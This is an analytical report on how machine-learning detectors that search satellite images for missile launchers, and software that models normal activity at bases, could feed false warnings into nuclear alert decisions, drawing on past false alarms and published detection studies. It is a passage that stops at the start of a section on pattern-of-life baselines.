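# Machine-Learning Intelligence Assessments and Nuclear Alert Decisions

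## How intelligence about an adversary's forces changes nuclear alert levels

Nuclear-armed states constantly monitor one another's nuclear posture, meaning where an adversary's missiles, bombers and submarines are, how ready they are and what they are doing. Satellites do much of this monitoring and send back more images than analysts can study closely. Intelligence agencies therefore use machine learning (software that learns a task from examples) to search the images, track routine activity at military bases and flag activity that might precede an attack. Analysts consider the software's findings and pass their own judgements to commanders and political leaders, who draw on them when deciding how ready their own nuclear forces should be. The question is whether software with no link to any weapon can still influence a nuclear decision.

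*The Defense Warning Network* (2013, updated in 2020), a US Department of Defense directive, sets out a fairly short formal route by which intelligence reaches nuclear commanders and the secretary of defense. It requires the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to work with US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, on warning of nuclear missile attack. It also has the intelligence staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, supply "indications and warning" to the secretary of defense. The route starts with the analysis of images and is the same whether a person or a program marks the missile launchers in them.

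### Warning before a launch and after it

Strategic warning is a judgement, made before any launch, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack has begun, such as missiles in flight. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, traces the distinction to the Cold War, when the overriding threat to the United States was a massive Soviet nuclear strike. Intelligence staffs were responsible for strategic warning and hoped to give it while the enemy was still preparing. The operational military handled tactical warning, which could come any time between launch and impact.

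Some writers have since come to use "strategic" for threats months or years away and "tactical" for those days or weeks away. A report that launchers left their garages this morning would be strategic warning in the old usage and tactical warning in the new one. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) proposes retiring both terms. The Cold War meanings are still more useful for nuclear forces because the kind of evidence available changes at launch. Before then, there are only preparations, which someone has to interpret.

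Interpretation starts from indicators, which are observable activities that analysts would expect to see if an adversary were preparing to attack, such as bomber crews moving to their aircraft or mobile launchers (vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile) leaving their base to hide. Indications and warning is the work of watching for such activities and telling leaders when they point to an attack. To interpret an indicator, analysts need a record of what is normal. According to Proctor, the handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon organisations that share this work, calls for a "statement of normalcy" for each indicator analysts develop. If a launcher leaves its garage every Tuesday for driver training, its absence on a Tuesday is not a sign of an attack.

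A satellite picture is also only one kind of evidence. Analysts are supposed to combine it with intercepted signals, human reports and open sources to produce an all-source assessment. Warning is one product of that process, but it treats unlikely explanations differently. Ordinary analysis looks for the most likely explanation, whereas the network's handbook, as Proctor quotes it, puts "possibilities over probabilities". The Department of Defense directive also counts it as a benefit of the network that minority opinions, which standard analysis often discounts, can rise through it. There is good reason for this bias, since the discipline was created in response to the failure to warn of Pearl Harbor. But it also means that a weak finding, including one from a machine, can be passed further up a warning system than it would be elsewhere. Proctor notes that warnings that come too early lead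 to the problem of the boy who cried wolf.

### Who sets the alert levels

An alert level is a formal grade of readiness that sets in advance what forces or staffs must do when a commander declares it. The best-known scale is DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition, which the Joint Chiefs introduced on 1 November 1959. Until then, the conditions had varied from one US command to another. According to a history by NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attack on North America, this could have caused great confusion in an emergency.

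*DEFCON DEFense CONdition*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes five levels of military readiness, with lower numbers meaning higher readiness. DEFCON 5 is normal peacetime readiness, and 4 brings more intelligence work and tighter security. Forces go above normal readiness at 3 and further at 2, and 1 is the maximum. The scale is used mainly for orders and reports between the Joint Chiefs, who answer to the president and the secretary of defense, and the heads of the large commands. Different commands can be at different levels. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Strategic Air Command, which had the bombers and long-range missiles, was at DEFCON 2 while most other US forces were at 3. A memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) that November records that the commands were allowed to return to 5 unless a specific situation required otherwise.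 Under an agreement of October 1959, the American and Canadian chiefs of staff had to consult their governments before raising NORAD's readiness in a period of international tension.

The United States can change its alert level, or DEFCON, without a missile launch. In October 1973, for example, US forces went to DEFCON 3 because US officials feared that the Soviet Union might intervene in the Arab–Israeli war.

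WATCHCON, short for watch condition, is a scale that expresses how worried a commander is about a threat and determines how closely intelligence staffs monitor it. The clearest public examples come from Korea, where the Combined Forces Command, a joint South Korean and US headquarters under an American general, sets the level. According to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018), some watch condition is always in force. On 28 May 2009, three days after North Korea's second nuclear test, the command went to WATCHCON 2, the first such rise in 31 months. The Korea Times (2009) reported that the step increased surveillance and reconnaissance, while the South Korean military's DEFCON stayed at 4, its usual level. A move to level 2 can add RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, destroyers with powerful radars, and spy satellites, according to a news graphic, *Watchcon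 stages*. The allies have not declared WATCHCON 1 since the Korean War ended in 1953.

The two scales therefore move separately, and officials usually respond to a worrying sign first by looking more closely. NORAD's papers from 1959 described even DEFCON 4 as an "increased intelligence watch". Looking more closely is mostly harmless, but it has one awkward consequence for automated searching, which depends on how a detector works.

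### What a detector reports

A phone holds 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show the family dog, and its owner asks the photo app to find the dog. The app uses a detector, a program trained to mark objects of a chosen kind in a picture and score each one, perhaps from 0 to 1, on how closely it matches what the program learned to look for. The score is not necessarily a probability. Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a picture goes into the results.

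Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5, the app returns 90 of the 100 dog photographs, along with 99 false alarms from the other 9,900, such as photographs of cats and cushions. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is 90 per cent. Precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 90 out of 189, or about 48 per cent. A higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms but also lose some of the dogs. No threshold avoids this trade-off unless the scores separate dogs from everything else perfectly.

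Now give the same app, with the same threshold, to somebody who has 10,000 photographs and only 10 of the dog. It finds 9 of them. It also returns about 100 false alarms, because it still goes wrong on one dogless picture in a hundred. Precision has dropped to roughly 8 per cent although the program has not changed at all. What changed is the base rate, meaning how common the object is before anyone looks. If r is recall, f the share of dogless pictures that the app wrongly returns, and b the base rate, then

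precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When b gets very small, precision goes towards zero however high the recall is, unless f shrinks along with it.

Most satellite pictures of forest roads contain no missile launcher, so a detector that does well on a test set full of launchers can produce mostly false alarms over real countryside. Even when a detector correctly identifies a launcher that has left its base, analysts can still be wrong to conclude that an attack is coming, because launchers go out on exercises far more often than they go out to start a war. Better image recognition helps reduce false detections but does almost nothing to prevent analysts from mistaking an exercise for preparation for an attack.

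A higher WATCHCON sends more pictures through the software. If the bases are quiet and the alarm threshold stays the same, twice as many pictures will produce about twice as many false alarms, when the staff is already worried. The preference for possibilities over probabilities adds more false alarms, because a warning staff that is afraid of missing something will tend to lower the threshold.

### Alarms that last minutes and judgements that last days

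Most public discussion of nuclear false alarms is about tactical warning. The most famous case happened in the United States in the early hours of 9 November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. Press reports at the time said that somebody had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, an account that UPI (2019) repeats and the collection calls a distortion.

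Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, received one telephone call reporting 250 missiles and a second reporting 2,200. He was about a minute from calling President Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems were reporting no launches. According to the explanation that Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, sent Carter (in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), officers at the Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon spotted anomalies within sixty seconds. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed nothing. Satellites had detected no launches either. The officers concluded in under six minutes that the attack was not real, and no US nuclear forces went on higher alert.

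In the Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, a satellite system signalled that missiles had been launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not report it as an attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cite his decision in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) as evidence of how much human judgement can matter. Petrov was taking a risk, but whatever he did, the alarm would be confirmed or disproved within about half an hour, the time a missile from the American Midwest would take to reach the Soviet Union.

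These episodes were dangerous. In 1979, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused routine messages to report missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that a false alert during a crisis, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test, could have ended much worse. Still, each alert rested on a definite claim that missiles were in flight, which independent sensors or the passage of time could show to be false.

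A strategic warning is hard to disprove quickly. Suppose an all-source assessment holds that an adversary has begun dispersing its mobile launchers in order to attack. Radar cannot show that nobody is preparing an attack. If another day passes without one, the adversary may never have planned to attack, or may not be ready yet. A new image of the launchers back in their garages would be strong evidence against the assessment, but getting one requires a satellite in the right place and, for an ordinary camera, a clear sky. In the meantime, people act on the assessment.

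In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence spent years gathering supposed signs of a Western first strike under a programme called Operation RYAN. When NATO rehearsed nuclear release in November 1983, Soviet forces raised their readiness and, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, relaxed only as the exercise ended. American intelligence also had to interpret ambiguous signs. According to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, Soviet aircraft were grounded for a week before a photograph of fully armed fighters in East Germany led to an American intelligence warning.

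Strategic errors are arguably the less dangerous kind because they develop slowly, leaving a week for checking rather than six minutes. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and nothing forces a check in the way that an incoming missile does. In the meantime, the mistaken side may raise its own alert level, which the adversary's satellites will see.

### What pledges of human control leave open

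Governments have responded to worries about artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons mainly by promising that humans will stay in control. According to the SIPRI paper, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions about nuclear use. Its references include a statement made after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, and a 2022 working paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

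The core of these promises is that a human must make the decision to launch. An officer who believes an assessment and recommends a higher alert level is a human making a decision, and so is the leader who agrees, even if the chain began with a detector that mistook a logging truck for a missile launcher. The three Western states went a little further than the usual summary of the pledges suggests, since their text covers human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which on a generous reading includes intelligence. But the text does not specify which actions are critical, and an analyst who glances at a machine's result and passes it on is arguably involved. SIPRI's summary of a longer study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), makes the broader criticism that national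 positions and the definitions of key concepts remain unclear.

Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems, and in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, from non-nuclear military uses. They argue that the non-nuclear uses still change the setting in which leaders make nuclear decisions. Their main example is decision-support software, some of which only organises and displays data, while some predicts events or recommends actions. In their view, even the way software displays information can be enough to push a reader towards an escalatory conclusion.

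Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It grows when users cannot see how the machine reached its answer or have no time to find out. Software is also better at questions that calculation can settle, such as where a ballistic missile will land, than at judging what an adversary intends, and strategic warning is largely about intentions. SIPRI argues that these systems create danger mainly by undermining the conditions people need for sound judgement, and "not so much by removing humans from the process entirely". SIPRI expects the effect to be worst where forces can launch within minutes, as in Russia and the United States, and milder in states such as India that usually store warheads apart from their launchers.

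Each step of the mechanism is plausible, and automation bias is an old problem in military systems. But the paper is a conceptual argument, full of "may" and "could", and it describes the subject as relatively underexplored. It leaves open whether artificial intelligence creates new risks or worsens old ones, a question SIPRI also put to a workshop with experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Agahi (2026), however, in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points to software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks, and suggests that similar tools could catch a faulty sensor before anyone believed it.

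Agahi also reports that the Pentagon plans technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. The 1979 incident is a reason for some suspicion of this plan, because Brown credited the quick recovery to information reaching commanders directly from the sensors, by more than one path. If every source passes through one program before a human sees it, an error in that program could look like agreement among the sources. It is not clear whether the planned system will keep the separate paths.

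### What is public and what is secret

The definitions, the DEFCON scale and the directive that assigns the work are public, and South Korea announces some WATCHCON changes on the day they happen. Governments do not disclose the details that would show how easily a machine's mistake could pass through this process uncaught, such as their current lists of indicators, the rules that turn a set of indicators into a higher watch condition, and the thresholds and error rates of the detectors they use on real launchers. Even the NORAD history from 1959 has censored passages right after its account of the agreement with Canada.

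The known false alarms had older causes, including moon echoes picked up by a radar in Greenland in 1960, test software in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980. The SIPRI paper gives no case in which a machine-learning error raised a nuclear alert. Agahi's example of artificial intelligence going wrong is a conventional strike that hit a school in Minab during the 2026 war against Iran. The US military used AI in that campaign to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets.

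The lack of a known nuclear case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Newspapers reported the 1979 alarm within days, but Brown's memo about it was not cleared for full release until November 2013. At that pace, the papers on a 2026 alert that a detector helped cause would be fully released around 2060.

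## How software finds missile launchers in satellite images

A search for launchers begins with tasking, which means choosing which places a satellite will image, when, and with which sensor. Once the images reach the ground, software searches them. Intelligence agencies do not publish how their systems work, but companies sometimes do. Chern, Groener and colleagues (2020), in *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)*, describe a system that the arms company Lockheed Martin built to search commercial satellite images for almost any type of object. They tested it on aircraft and fracking wells, not missile launchers, but a launcher search would follow the same steps.

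### From the image to the report

The user draws a box on a map, picks a type of object and can also set a range of dates. The system then fetches the images. WorldView-3, a commercial satellite, takes images with 30-centimetre pixels, fine enough to show a car. Sentinel-2, a European public satellite, takes images with 10-metre pixels but covers the same place every 5 to 12 days.

The software next cuts the image into small squares, a step called tiling. One satellite image can hold more than 500 million pixels, far more than a detector can process at once. The squares overlap so that a launcher cut off at the edge of one square appears whole in another.

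The detector then goes through the tiles. It is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that its makers tune on labelled examples until its output matches the labels. Pritt (2020), in *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery*, also from Lockheed Martin, describes a simple version in which a small window slides across the image and the network scores the contents of each window. Faster designs mark and score all the objects in a tile in one pass. Either way, the software keeps only the detections that score above the threshold. By default, the Lockheed Martin system uses the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, a single number that combines precision (P) and recall (R):

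F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 weights missed objects and false alarms equally, which is reasonable for counting wells but less so for warning. Users can change the setting.

Because the windows overlap, the software usually detects the same object several times. A merging step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it, but this doesn't always work. In one of Pritt's airport images, a window containing the wing tips of two neighbouring aircraft scored highly enough to be kept as a third aircraft. The same error in a row of parked launchers would add an extra launcher to the count.

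Finally, the software converts the object's position in the image into a position on the ground and saves it in a database with the object's type, the date, the time and the sensor. Analysts see a small box on a map and can zoom in on it. The system can also keep a "watch box" on a port or an airfield and alert the user when ships arrive or aircraft leave. Chern and colleagues recommend this for indications and warning.

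### What a launcher looks like from orbit

A launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 670 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels, but only 60 in one with one-metre pixels. With ten-metre pixels it is two pixels long and a third of a pixel wide, so it blends into the road. Al-Emadi, Weber and colleagues (2025) point out in *VME*, their study of vehicle detection in the Middle East, that a detector has to rely heavily on the surroundings when a vehicle covers so few pixels. This helps when launchers are in their usual kinds of places, but it can also lead a detector to report an ordinary truck as a launcher because it is parked in a likely clearing.

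Cloud blocks an ordinary camera completely, while haze and dust blur the image. Satellites also seldom pass straight overhead. When they view the ground at a slant, trees and buildings can hide a vehicle, and each pixel covers more ground. Researchers tend to exclude such cases. Al-Emadi and colleagues accepted only images with less than 20 per cent cloud, pixels of 50 centimetres or smaller and a viewing angle within 30 degrees of vertical. The Lockheed Martin analysts deleted objects under cloud from their training and test images. The published scores therefore apply to good conditions, but an agency in a crisis would have to use whatever images it could get.

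Camouflage nets, paint and tree cover make a launcher harder to tell from its background, and a roof hides it altogether. Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area* describes two drive-through tunnels, each about 350 metres long, that could in theory hold a dozen launchers for the DF-41, an intercontinental missile. Their purpose is uncertain. But recall, as researchers measure it, covers only objects that are visible in the image, so a detector with 90 per cent recall may still miss most of a force that is under cover. Hiding can also backfire. China put inflatable domes over missile silos during construction, and within a month, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York, researchers had used the domes to find three more silo fields. (Decoys and other deliberate tricks against the software are a separate problem.)

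Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night. They send out microwave pulses and combine the echoes collected along their path into an image, a method known as synthetic aperture radar. Each pixel's brightness shows how strongly the ground or object reflected the pulse back, not its colour. A smooth road looks dark because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite, while metal corners look bright. Tall objects seem to lean towards the satellite, and grainy noise covers the whole image. A truck appears as a cluster of bright points that can change considerably when the angle shifts by a few degrees. A detector trained on photographs therefore needs retraining on radar images.

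High accuracy in tests on radar images can be misleading. Researchers have reported 96 per cent accuracy on MSTAR, the best-known collection of radar images of military vehicles, which dates from the 1990s. But in the standard test, the viewing angles of the training and test images are only two degrees apart, at 17 and 15 degrees. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examines how much recognition programs depend on the background, using MSTAR and a newer collection that shows 40 civilian vehicle models at angles from 15 to 60 degrees. The newer collection has two tests. One divides the images at random, so the same scenes appear in training and testing. The other trains on two simple scenes and tests on three cluttered ones, which is closer to what an agency would face.

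The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of North Korea's roads up to 50 times a day, and that eight drones could keep about 97 per cent under constant watch. Loss (2019) cites these figures in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, a report for Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and notes that the calculation assumes a person or software recognises every launcher the sensors capture.

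### The Missouri search for missile sites in China

The best public measurement of that recognition step over a large area is almost a decade old. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri used a neural network to search 88,643 square kilometres along the coast of south-eastern China for air-defence missile sites. The area contained 16 sites, two of which were missing from the public list the team started with.

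The researchers had only 94 training images of Chinese missile sites from outside the search area. They expanded these to almost 900,000 by shifting, mirroring and rotating each image and adding black-and-white versions. They started from a network that had already learned general visual features from 1.2 million ordinary photographs, a technique called transfer learning. They used images of places five kilometres north, south, east and west of each real site as examples of what was not a missile site.

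The software divided the search area into 19.7 million overlapping squares, each 256 metres across. The team set the threshold at 99 per cent confidence, because 50 per cent would have produced too many false alarms to be practical. That left 9,278 detections, which the merging step grouped into 2,079 candidate sites. Six people then went through the candidates, accepting or rejecting each.

Four of the reviewers had never analysed satellite images before. They took about 42 minutes on average and reached an F1 score of about 90 per cent. Three students with hundreds of hours of experience had searched the area by eye, without the software, and reached the same score in about 60 hours. After adjusting for a small difference in the area searched, Marcum and colleagues calculated that the reviewers using the software were 81 times as fast. The computer's own search took about 13 hours, though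 SpaceNews mistakenly reported the reviewers' 42 minutes as the computer's search time.

Only 15 of the network's 2,079 candidates were real sites, so its precision before human review was about 0.7 per cent. The reviewers raised precision to about 95 per cent by rejecting nearly all the false candidates at a glance. The network had also detected the last of the 16 real sites, with 99.999 per cent confidence, but no neighbouring square had scored above the threshold. The merging step therefore treated the detection as noise and removed it, so none of the six reviewers saw it.

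Mobile launchers are harder to find than these sites. The air-defence sites in the study are up to about 250 metres across, usually have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, and do not move. Marcum and colleagues labelled their examples by the pattern of pads because the launch vehicles were so often out on exercise or under cover. They also used images with one-metre pixels, which are too coarse to show a single launcher clearly. Curt Davis, who led the work, told SpaceNews that finding North Korea's mobile launchers was "a harder problem", since a launcher can hide in a cave and come out only to fire.

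To reduce the false alarms, the Missouri group later had neural networks detect the separate parts of a site and combined the results by position (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*). This suits a fixed site, because finding several of its parts close together makes each detection more credible. A single launcher on a forest road may have only a few support vehicles nearby, or nothing at all, to corroborate a detection.

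### Detectors far from their training data

Al-Emadi and colleagues tested how well vehicle detectors work in places unlike those in their training images. They built a collection called VME from satellite images of 54 cities in 12 Middle Eastern countries, with more than 100,000 labelled vehicles. They then trained detectors on five older public collections and tested them on cars in the VME images. The score in the table, which runs from 0 to 100, averages precision over all levels of recall. A detection counts as correct if its box and the true box share at least half of their combined area.

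| Training images | Score on test images from the same collection | Score on the Middle East |
|---|---|---|
| VEDAI | 87.7 | 4.7 |
| FAIR1M-2.0 | 90.3 | 16.7 |
| DIOR | 65.8 | 47.7 |
| DOTA-v2.0 | 37.1 | 55.3 |
| xView | 51.4 | 56.4 |
| All five together | 72.8 | 62.3 |
| VME only | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| All five and VME | 74.4 | 86.4 |

The first two rows show the most alarming drops, including one from 90 on the detector's own kind of image to 17 on another region's. Nobody could have predicted the second score from the first. Two of the detectors did better on the Middle East than on their own test images, probably because their own were harder, so the fairest comparison is between the scores in the last column. The five older collections together contain seven times as many labelled cars for training as VME does, but the detector trained on them scored 24 points lower. The Missouri team had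 seen something similar. Their network did slightly better with 94 Chinese examples than with 2,209 from around the world, although the Chinese test was also easier because the sites there look more alike.

A detector can work well in a new place. Chern and colleagues trained theirs on fracking wells in Pennsylvania, New Mexico, Canada and Russia, then ran it on North Dakota, which it had never processed. Recall was 90 per cent and precision 85 per cent, as good as in the training locations. The test covered only 44 wells, and North Dakota is not very different from the Canadian prairie. Still, the result suggests that varied training images help a lot.

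Two other details of the VME study matter for launchers. The same type of detector scored 86 on cars but only 51 on trucks, even though trucks are bigger, most likely because it was trained on 63,000 cars and only 4,000 trucks. The researchers also threw out image tiles with no obvious objects, such as those that were all green or all desert, to save money on labelling. Most tiles in a launcher search would be like these. Even without them, false alarms from the background were the car detector's largest source of error after badly placed boxes.

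No comparable public test exists for missile forces. Sara Al-Sayed, a fellow at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, studies how bias in training data might affect the interpretation of images of strategic weapons, and how that could affect nuclear stability. The group's profile of her, *Sara Al-Sayed*, describes this research programme but gives no results.

### The classified programme and the growth of Maven

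The US military has been working in secret on finding missile launchers with software since at least 2018. Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* (2018) described several classified programmes, citing more than half a dozen sources. Their aims included tracking mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, and searching satellite images and other data for signs of preparations to launch a nuclear-capable missile. Officials hoped that early warning would give the government time for diplomacy or, if an attack was imminent, to destroy the missiles on the ground. The research was not certain to succeed when Reuters described it, and no public document shows how it turned out.

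*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, argues that the United States, China and Russia all use the search for missile launchers as a model for bringing artificial intelligence into their targeting.

Since then, the growth of a more general tool has become public. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts get through drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. In 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the part that deals with images, now called NGA Maven. By May 2025 it had 20,000 active users, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), which quotes the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth. That was more than four times as many as in March 2024 and more than twice as many as in January 2025. Maven Smart System, a separate product from the software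 company Palantir, combines images with many other kinds of data.

Whitworth said that NGA Maven was available to every combatant command. That would include Strategic Command and its nuclear forces, though he did not say what they do with it. In one exercise, he said, a targeting team's work went from hours to minutes. *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that Maven helped to locate rocket launchers in Yemen. None of this includes an error rate, and the gain in speed does not show how many detections were correct.

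*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that wants the government to adopt artificial intelligence faster, counts tracking launchers among the "proven functions" of computer vision and says the remaining problem is adoption. Some evidence from outside government supports this. In 2026 the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite images of US forces in the Middle East, some of them shortly before the US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Defence Industry Europe's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets* says the company used artificial intelligence to process the images, and NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine* describes labels that gave aircraft types, missile defence systems and exact positions. A large intelligence agency can presumably do more. But F-22 fighters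 on the tarmac of a known airbase are far easier to identify than a launcher under trees.

### Whether there are enough pictures of launchers

Loss made the main technical case against automated launcher hunting in 2019, drawing on a paper by Joseph Johnson, his co-author on a shorter article. They note that there are few confirmed pictures of mobile launchers and an enormous number of pictures of other vehicles. With such an imbalance, training that rewards accuracy may produce a program that never reports a launcher. If 20 vehicles in 100,000 are launchers, that program is right 99.98 per cent of the time. Engineers could add synthetic launcher pictures, but Loss expects that the detector would then report ordinary vehicles that resemble the synthetic launchers.

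The first half of the argument is weaker than it looks, because engineers can give rare objects more weight in training, as Pritt did, and can judge a detector by recall and precision. A program that never reports a launcher scores zero on both. The Missouri search also showed that 94 real examples can be enough for a distinctive object. However, rotating and mirroring those 94 pictures added no new season, paint scheme or type of camouflage. Pritt's results for rare vehicles were also poor. His 60-class program had to recognise ground graders, a kind of road-building machine, from 83 examples. It found 37 per cent of ground graders, and 24 per cent of its reports of them were correct.

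Pritt's next experiment is more encouraging. A detector for excavators kept mistaking ground graders for them, so he trained it to recognise ground graders as a separate class, using the same 83 examples. Its recall for excavators rose from 89 to 95 per cent and its precision from 81 to 91 per cent. An agency can do the same for launchers if it knows which trucks its detector confuses with them.

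Synthetic images have improved since 2019, but there is little public evidence that they solve this problem. *Change Detection in Satellite Imagery With Region Proposal Networks*, an article on a Pentagon information site, describes a program that compares images of the same place at different times. It demonstrates the program on images of aircraft generated by a physics simulator, which doesn't address Loss's worry about how the detector would perform on real trucks.

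Another way to deal with scarce examples is to adapt one of the newest general models. *LEVIRDet* (2026) presents a million-scale collection of labelled overhead images in 159 categories, along with a foundation model, a large network that others can adapt to new tasks. A network already trained to recognise many kinds of vehicle should need fewer examples to recognise one more. But even a large collection can have very few examples of some classes. xView, for years a standard collection of this kind, has 316,138 buildings and 17 examples in its general class for railway vehicles.

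Public image collections of military vehicles are still small, and most show the vehicles from drones or the ground. *AutoDetect* (2025) describes large, representative military collections as scarce and had to assemble its own from online sources, with 1,456 images in three classes (civilian cars, military trucks and tanks). *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) uses 1,700 drone images and includes missiles as a class. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests ready-made detectors on small and partly hidden military vehicles, but it puts tanks, trucks, cars and buses into a single class, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector could tell a launcher from a bus. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) is more realistic. It uses clear, centred pictures along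 with frames from videos of the war in Ukraine and images from a field trial with bad weather, camouflage and small objects.

Intelligence agencies have decades of secret images of real launchers, far more than are publicly available, so the shortage of public images is only a rough guide to the shortage agencies face. They are still short of images of the situation that matters most, an adversary dispersing its launchers for war, because it has rarely or never happened.

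Chern and colleagues directly compared sharper and coarser images, and recall for fracking wells was 94 per cent with 30-centimetre pixels and 88 per cent with ten-metre ones. This counts against another of Loss's arguments, that sharper images would make recognition harder because the extra detail would interfere with it.

His strongest argument is that a vehicle is a launcher because of its function, which may not be visible from above. People also have difficulty identifying launchers from the air. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and their crews reported destroying about 80. The official air power survey could not confirm any of these claims. Most or all of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked the same as launchers on infrared and radar sensors.

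Loss asked whether artificial intelligence could make a disarming strike possible, which would require finding practically every launcher. He concluded that it could not make leaders certain of doing so. That conclusion offers no reassurance about false warnings, because a detector much too unreliable to support a first strike can still produce a steady flow of reports that launchers have left their bases. A shortage of good training images makes those reports less reliable.

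### Twenty launchers in 100,000 square kilometres

Suppose an agency searches 100,000 square kilometres, somewhat less than the area of North Korea, on a day when 20 launchers are in the open. The detector has a recall of 0.9 and produces 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre, or one in every 100. If N is the number of exposed launchers, A the area, r the recall and f the number of false alarms per square kilometre, then

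precision = rN / (rN + fA) = 18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8 per cent.

The detector finds 18 of the 20 launchers and also makes 1,000 false reports.

These numbers are invented, but the assumed false-alarm rate is lower than the rates in Missouri and North Dakota. The Missouri network left about 2,064 false candidates in 88,643 square kilometres, or 0.023 per square kilometre, more than twice the assumed rate. The rate in the North Dakota test was about 0.06. Both involved objects much larger than a truck. A modern detector may do considerably better, but in this example it would need a rate of about 0.0002, or one false alarm in 5,000 square kilometres, for half its reports to be correct.

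Analysts, or another program with sharper images, would check the 1,018 raw detections before any reached a commander. If this check removed 98 per cent of the false reports and mistakenly removed 10 per cent of the true ones, about 16 true reports and 20 false ones would remain, and precision would rise to about 45 per cent. The Missouri reviewers removed more than 99.9 per cent of false candidates, and the novices among them wrongly rejected about 8 per cent of the real sites they saw. But they were looking for a ring of launch pads. Telling a launcher from a tanker truck would take longer than the 1.2 seconds they spent on each candidate, and they would probably make more mistakes.

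On another day, all the launchers are in their garages. The detector still makes 1,000 false reports, and the check still removes 98 per cent of them. That leaves the agency with 20 reports, compared with 36 on the day the launchers were out. All 20 are wrong, although the software and the analysts are working as well as before.

The number of false alarms will vary from day to day, so analysts cannot simply subtract the usual 20. If the false alarms were independent of one another, chance alone would typically move the number up or down by four or five. In practice, many will have a common cause. A depot full of long trucks may produce the same false reports every morning, which analysts can learn to ignore. But fresh snow, or a harvest that puts hundreds of unfamiliar trucks on the roads, can produce a burst of new ones across the country on the same day. On a map, that burst could look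 very much like launchers dispersing.

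## How software learns normal activity at nuclear bases and flags departures from it

Analysts who find 20 reports of launchers away from their garages one morning need to know how many they get on an ordinary morning to judge whether to worry. Software can estimate the usual number from months or years of earlier detections. Analysts call the normal rhythm of activity at a place its pattern of life and use it as the baseline for spotting change.

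### From repeated counts to an alarm

The software starts by counting the vehicles in view each time a satellite passes over a garrison, the base where a missile unit keeps its launchers. Each count is only a snapshot, because one satellite in low orbit passes over a given spot about once a day (Defense One, 2025). Many passes yield no usable count. Tearline's *North Korea*, a study of traffic in the city of Hamhung, excluded many days because cloud would have made the totals too low. It also excluded cloudless days when images of different parts of the city were taken at different times of day.

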